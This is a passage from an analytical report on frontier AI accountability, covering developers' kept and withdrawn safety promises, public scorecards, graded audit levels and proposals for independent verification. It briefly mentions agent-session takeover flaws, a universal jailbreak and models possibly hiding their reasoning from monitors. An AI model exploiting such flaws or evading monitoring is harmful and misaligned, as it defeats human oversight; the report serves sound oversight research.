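Governments also took little visible action. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

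### When developers credit outside testers

Developers sometimes credit outsiders with a change. OpenAI writes that the American and British government institutes' tests of frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse "led to concrete improvements in our systems". That sentence alone probably wouldn't count as a response in the Belfer Center study, because it doesn't name a flaw or a fix.

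OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had restructured its safeguards as a result. These are the companies' own accounts, but the testers could have contradicted them.

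Both companies were dealing with security flaws, which engineers know how to fix. A finding that a model may be able to hide its reasoning is harder to respond to, because there is no known fix. Outside reviewers have also led companies to correct what they write, which helps readers but doesn't change the model. For example, METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its 2025 pilot risk report.

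The timing of a test also limits which decisions it can affect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the institute outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Findings that arrive this late can still affect the public release, but not the decision to let staff use the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies also make safety commitments on their own initiative. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay new models whenever it could not yet follow the safety rules those models required. It grouped the rules into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most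 notable aspect".

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of how the policy changed after that. When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, it admitted several small breaches of the first version, such as finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic elicitation techniques out of others. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

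In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Its policy from earlier that year had required security strong enough to stop most insiders from stealing the model, but that same month Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the company began to apply it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the main promise, still describing itself as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

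Anthropic gave up that promise in version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite that separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay its own work in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
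- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation the counterfactual argument assumes. The new policy also reverses the reasoning in the 2023 footnote, because rivals' actions can now justify going ahead. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

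Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Governments had also moved slowly. And some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company, since a report by the research organisation RAND calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. That is a fair point, and changing the policy openly was better than pretending to comply.

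Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, in which case the duty to pause never took effect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments anyway. "Withdrew" seems more accurate than "broke", but the promise is gone either way for anyone who was relying on it. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped this one because it thought that situation, with rivals pressing on while it paused, had become likely enough to prepare for.

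In April 2026 the company clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, as it always could. When it announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, version 3.0 would not have required it to stop for that reason alone.

A smaller promise from 2023 is easier to judge. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said it would write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. By the time it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it had added capability thresholds that required stronger safeguards. But nine months later it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined", and then it stopped using lists of required controls for future levels. Outsiders can check this without inside access because both the promise and the admission are on Anthropic's website.

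### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and staff could ask for more in between, but the sources said managers routinely turned the team down. Most thought the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. The *New Yorker* later reported a figure of 1% to 2%, which fits these accounts.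 It also reported that the team got the oldest hardware, a claim Tech Brew repeats.

The promise was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. It also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

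The sources' accounts make it hard to believe that OpenAI was on course in 2024 to keep its promise. The company could argue that it still has time, since the four years end in July 2027. It could also argue that other alignment work counts, since it made the promise to the effort rather than to one team. Readers can't check whether it has caught up, because only OpenAI has the figures.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. When Jan Leike resigned and publicly complained about the shortage of computing power, Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that "we need to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes". They described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about future ones. That approach may be sensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

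### The Seoul commitments and xAI's framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below them.

At least twelve companies published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai still had none by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both had promised in Seoul to publish one, Z.ai under its earlier name of Zhipu, so they were 16 months late. The institute's reviewers write that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and that Z.ai defers to guidance from the Chinese government. These attitudes may explain why neither company published a framework, but they don't excuse promising to publish one.

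The promise not to go ahead with a dangerous model has weakened even at companies that met the deadline. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, that Meta had retreated from its own, and that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. It is debatable whether any of this breaks the Seoul promise, because the text lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can loosen its framework and still say it is following it.

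xAI arrived at the Paris deadline with a draft, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It took about six, and the finished framework appeared in August 2025. So xAI kept its promise, but about three months late.

xAI's disclosures about outside testing are harder to use. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the company said it had commissioned outside tests before wide internal use, and had released the same version of the model that the final round of tests covered. Those would be good practices, but xAI didn't name the evaluators, so nobody can ask them what they found or whether xAI fixed it. In 2026 the company did not return the institute's survey at all.

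### What public scorecards measure

Several groups score developers to try to save readers this work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers the voluntary AI commitments that the White House announced in 2023. It scores 16 companies: the 15 that signed that year and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Overall scores range from 13.3% to 83.3%. On third-party reporting of flaws, the average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. The researchers looked for things such as bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. A company can score well on that without fixing the reported flaws. The Belfer Center study covers whether companies fix them.

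The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and impact. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. But the researchers had also added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

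xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, and disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. Without those two companies, the average would have been about 45. Some of the fall therefore comes from the change in who took the test and how hard it was, and doesn't mean that every company became more secretive.

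The scores may also depend on how much a company cooperates. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, that submitted their own reports. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The index covers models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

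The AI Safety Index assesses more broadly how responsibly companies develop and deploy their systems. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area results to get an overall score. The table gives the results overall and for three of the six areas. An overall score of 4.0 is an A.

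| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
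| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It counts for a sixth of the overall grade, the same as information sharing, so a company can make up for a poor plan by publishing a lot. For readers who mainly worry about losing control of AI, the existential safety grade is therefore more useful than the overall one.

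The large gaps in the table probably reflect real differences, but the small ones don't. The institute sets no fixed weights within an area, so each expert decides what matters most, and a different panel could easily put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

Some of the marks reward companies more for making promises than for acting on them. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing measure whether a company joined a voluntary scheme, signed a commitment or answered a survey. Two of these cover the institute's own survey and the Statement on Superintelligence, which it organised. Z.ai also got some credit under safety frameworks for signing commitments, though it hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

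The most important limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't independently verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. The evidence also stops on June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face, the release of Astra and the arrival of METR's staff at Anthropic. A high grade is therefore evidence that a company publishes good policies and has few known scandals, but much weaker evidence that it follows those policies when nobody is watching. Low grades are often more informative, because it is easy to confirm that a company has no safety framework.

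### What past promises imply about ones that nobody can check yet

The promises from Anthropic, OpenAI, the Seoul signatories and xAI are among the best known in the industry. They aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate how often developers keep their word. But within this group, the easier promises were kept more often. Most of the companies that promised to publish a framework did so, sometimes late. Setting aside a fifth of a company's computing power or pausing training is harder. By the available accounts, OpenAI was far from providing the promised computing power when it disbanded the team, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training.

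A company's good record on promises that are easy to keep is therefore weak evidence that it will keep hard ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company can be relied on to keep a hard safety promise. If both reliable and unreliable companies publish a promised document 90% of the time, seeing the document leaves the chance at 50%. But if a reliable company would withdraw a hard promise before it came due 10% of the time, and an unreliable one 60% of the time, a withdrawal lowers the chance that the company is reliable to about 14%. These numbers are invented, and a reader who finds Anthropic's reasons convincing would choose numbers that lower the chance less, but any reader should learn more from what a company does when a promise becomes hard to keep.

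Companies have also slowed down when they had not promised to. Anthropic says it delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September. These cases suggest that the companies' leaders will sometimes slow down when they are worried enough. But relying on this means trusting their judgement about when to worry, which no written promise controls.

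Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible deserves little weight for the same reason. The 2023 promise to pause was much more specific, and it still lasted less than two and a half years. Altman's promise to give outside researchers "employee level" access is vague too, but the researchers will know whether they got that access, and they can tell everyone else if their contracts allow.

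## What would stronger verification require?

An outside evaluator can work in a developer's office for months and still miss a model that nobody tells them about. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks' testing of one system to permanent monitoring meant to catch a company that is lying.

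### The four AI Assurance Levels

AAL-1 gives limited assurance. An auditor typically spends a few weeks on one AI system, with access to several versions of the model and its chain of thought, and can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies an overview of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model, which the auditor largely accepts without checking. This kind of audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it can't find an undisclosed second model or abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. An auditor could reasonably conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

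AAL-2 gives moderate assurance and takes months at least. Auditors look at the company as well as the model. They read unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs and records of release decisions, and interview staff in several departments. They also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that they are examining the model customers use. They can then conclude that the company's results are valid and that it followed its own rules for a particular release.

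At AAL-2, auditors still have to trust that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of safety decisions, ten of which show that staff skipped a required check. Auditors who read 50 records at random will miss all ten about 60% of the time. If someone has removed those ten records, the auditors will always miss them. This is why the two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud.

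AAL-3 gives high assurance through an engagement lasting several years. Auditors have the model's weights and training data, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and can examine anything they choose. Someone other than the company must pay them. They could conclude that the company has done no secret training run above an agreed size, provided the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

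AAL-4 is for that sceptic. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously, inspect its buildings at short notice and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Auditors could then confirm whether a company is obeying a restriction, even if it is rich and trying hard to deceive them. They would still have to trust well-studied cryptography, and could miss a method of cheating that nobody had thought of.

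In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already perform AAL-1 audits and might be able to perform AAL-2 audits by mid-2026. If serious investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for leading companies.

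### Where current arrangements fall on the scale

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra's hacking ability resembles AAL-1. The institute tested particular models with their safeguards off, and its conclusion covers those models, not how OpenAI runs its business. Some earlier pre-release tests lasted less than a week, which is short even for AAL-1.

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 on that question, because METR used internal data and interviews instead of relying on the company's summary. But the assessment didn't cover Anthropic's security or most of its safeguards. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and nobody accredits them yet. METR's access is in some ways better than AAL-2 requires, but it doesn't meet AAL-3, because METR depends on Anthropic's permission and has no authority to examine whatever it likes.

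OpenAI has started to move in the same direction. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover secure work on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Those are features of AAL-2, but a pilot on selected topics won't support a conclusion about the whole company. The outside tests that xAI reported in 2025 can't be placed on the scale because xAI didn't name the testers.

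### What auditors have in other industries

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted AI to be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are. Those industries have several things that AI lacks.

| | Finance | Aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Detailed rules for accounts and audits | Airworthiness requirements | Rules for trials and manufacturing | No agreed measure of "safe enough" |
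| Who checks | Licensed auditors, whom a regulator inspects | Regulators and organisations they approve | Regulators' own reviewers and inspectors | Mostly evaluators the developer invites |
| Duty to respond | Listed companies must correct material errors | Airlines must carry out mandatory safety directives | Companies must report serious side effects, and regulators can stop sales | Rarely any duty to answer an outside finding |
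| Liability | Investors can sue the company and sometimes its auditor | Victims can sue, and regulators can ground aircraft | Patients can sue, and regulators can prosecute | Penalties for some false statements |

The duty to respond may be the most important of these. Developers gave no specific public response to most of the findings in the Belfer Center study, whereas airlines must follow mandatory safety directives to be allowed to fly.

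In finance, an auditor who can't get the necessary information has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. In aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the conditions of its approval must apply to amend it. AI audits need a similar rule, since a developer can change its model or safeguards a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that lapse automatically after such a change.

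Even licensed auditors with good access can give false assurance. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and approved its accounts year after year. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated four years of profits by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Andersen had professional standards to follow, but it risked losing $52 million a year in fees if it upset Enron.

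Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and banning those auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. American rules also bar auditors from close business partnerships with their audit clients. Accenture sells services based on Claude, so it probably couldn't audit Anthropic under similar rules.

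### Technical methods that reduce the need for trust

A developer can commit to a test plan before a test, without revealing it to competitors, by publishing the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing one comma in the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same string. Suppose a company writes a test plan that includes the pass mark, publishes its hash on Monday, and runs the test on Tuesday. An auditor who later receives the plan can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company didn't change the pass mark after seeing the score.

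Publishing a hash of a plan can't show that the plan's pass mark was sensible. A company could also prepare ten plans, publish their hashes in different places and reveal only the plan that suited it. To prevent this, it should have to list every hash in one register. And if someone enters a false result in a log, a hash can only prove that nobody has changed it since. Hashing is a mature technology, but Brundage and colleagues assign tamper-evident logs across a developer's whole infrastructure to AAL-4, a level they considered infeasible in January.

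**Checking that the tested model is the one in use.** An auditor can send the same requests to the audited copy and to the public product, then compare how often each gives particular answers. If the patterns match closely, the copy and the product are probably the same model. The company could defeat this test by recognising the auditor's requests and sending them to the audited copy, so the auditor should use ordinary customer accounts. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of statistical check at AAL-2.

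A stronger method is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of exactly what software and weights it has loaded. They place this at AAL-4. Neither method can show that the model is safe, and matching weights aren't enough if the surrounding safeguards differ. Checking only the weights would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors.

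**Secure testing environments.** Developers worry that auditors will leak model weights, and auditors worry that developers will train models on the test questions. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, can address both worries. The auditor's questions and the developer's model go in, an agreed program runs the test, and only the agreed results come out. The enclave can also prove which program ran, but not that the developer supplied the right model or that the questions were good. It is also a poor substitute for open-ended investigation, since an auditor often doesn't know what to ask before seeing something odd. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

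Training a frontier model takes many chips, so an auditor can look for secret training runs by accounting for how every chip was used. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 97% of them, about 2.2 million chip-hours are missing, the equivalent of 3,000 chips running all month. That rules out a secret run that used more than 2.2 million chip-hours that month, but 3,000 chips could still do a lot of fine-tuning, such as removing a finished model's safeguards.

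The method also misses chips that the company never declared, including any it rents under another name. It doesn't show what a declared run was for unless the auditor can check the logs. Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to take companies' figures on trust.

### Proposals for shared or compulsory checks

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that they also agreed on the need for a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Their more detailed proposals differ on who controls the checks and what happens when a company fails one.

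The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most powerful signatories but the least force. Donald Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

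This is a sensible structure, and Anthropic's classifier gap is the kind of fault the second layer should catch. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Reports that go only to the board also don't help outsiders judge the company.

Amodei signed the accord, but two months later he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from legislation instead:

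1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without people. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
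5. The law moderates how fast AI improves across the whole industry.

This is stronger than a check before release because it includes the power to stop internal use. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't block models arbitrarily or in secret.

Anthropic had already proposed in June that each developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Shopping can make an unsafe model much more likely to pass, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A company that can try all five and publish the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass. If someone else assigns the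 company a single evaluator, the chance is 20%.

OpenAI's June blueprint would give the government less power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the value of the check would depend on CAISI's staffing. If five developers each released six models a year, and each evaluation took one team a month, CAISI would need three teams to keep up.

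In its November proposal for shared safety standards, OpenAI instead suggests that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would focus on whether people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't set the first threshold or specify how a company would pass the check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that it leaves open who would verify the result. Without a verifier, the proposal is close to the safety frameworks companies already write for themselves, except that companies would share the thresholds.

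OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model will do better on text it saw in training. Companies would need to test on text that none of them had trained on, chosen by someone independent.

In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, compares it with FINRA, which brokerage firms fund to police their own industry under government oversight. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but SiliconANGLE reports that once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment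 in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

Thirty days is about long enough for an AAL-1 audit but too short for an AAL-2 audit. A test at that stage may also come too late to affect internal use.

Fathom, which has spent two years developing the idea of independent verification organisations, would separate the jobs further. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government decides what outcomes count as safe, and licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. A draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, includes a version of this. A verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and those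 of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot.

Fathom wants checks on catastrophic risks to be compulsory, but admits that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better. This matters because verifiers that compete for a developer's business have the same reason to be lenient as Arthur Andersen did.

| Proposal | Who appoints the auditor | Who sets the standard | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
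|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, in the absence of any other rule | The companies, meeting regularly | A committee of the company's board | The board sees that someone fixes the problem |
| Amodei's principles | The government tests models or licenses others to do so | The government | Evaluators or regulators see sensitive details | The government can block release, internal use or training |
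| OpenAI's June blueprint | The developer | CAISI, but only for audit methods | The government | Advice, with no power to block |
| OpenAI's November standards | Left open | Developers, by agreement | Left open | The developer waits until its safeguards are adequate |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body does the tests | The body, under government oversight | The body, with publication left open | Eventually, no deployment in the United States |
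| Draft bill with independent verifiers | The government licenses the verifiers | The government | The verifier, and attorneys general after a serious failure | A court can order a halt or impose penalties |

On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between governments covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have yet to negotiate who would do the checks and what would happen to a company that failed one. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so British law probably won't back the compact at first.

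### Objections to stronger checks

The secrets an auditor holds could leak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. This is a good argument against giving one organisation copies of everyone's weights, but a weaker one against auditors who work on the developer's premises and equipment, with different people seeing different parts of the evidence. Companies already let outsiders examine sensitive information this way before a merger. Still, more people would know important secrets if audits were compulsory, so the auditors' security would need inspecting too.

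Audits could also cost too much for small companies. A $1 million audit would equal 20% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $5 million, but 0.2% for one with sales of $500 million, the point at which California's strictest duties begin. Governments could require expensive audits only from companies near the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five such developers, so a government could probably assess them itself. Even if an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year for each, the total would be $25 million, about a sixteenth of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend on evaluation in an average year. But as methods get cheaper, a small company can also build a dangerous model, so the rule should depend on what a model can do as well as on its developer's revenue.

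Companies may gain control of the body meant to check them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded testing to the credit ratings that lost the public's trust in 2008, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to prevent industry control by having more public than industry representatives on its board, but the public members can have conflicts of interest too. The council's article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and that other sources fund the people who define "safe". That would help, but AI companies could still influence the definition because they employ so many of the experts.

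Immature tests are a harder problem. Benchmarks become too easy, and results often come without uncertainty estimates. A compulsory test that can't detect a danger might do harm by giving a dangerous model official approval. But much of an audit doesn't depend on better tests. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported the bad results, kept its classifiers on and followed its own release rules. Until the science improves, they should certify those facts rather than certify that a model is "safe".

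Finally, rules that bind American companies might let foreign ones overtake them. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Hassabis's requirement would cover any company deploying a frontier model in the United States, but it wouldn't stop people from downloading open weights or foreign developers from using their models at home. Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to chips and data centres, protect model weights and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. If that kept the American lead large enough, the United States could accept some delay. A 30-day review would use up a third to a half of a two- or three-month lead, but only if the developer would otherwise have released the model straight away.

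The alternative is to inspect the foreign competitors as well. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and ways to report incidents. Shared definitions would help, but neither the US nor China is likely to accept the other's word on its most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for this situation. Until AAL-4 is feasible, an agreement would have to rely on what inspectors can check more easily, such as whether the largest data centres are running.
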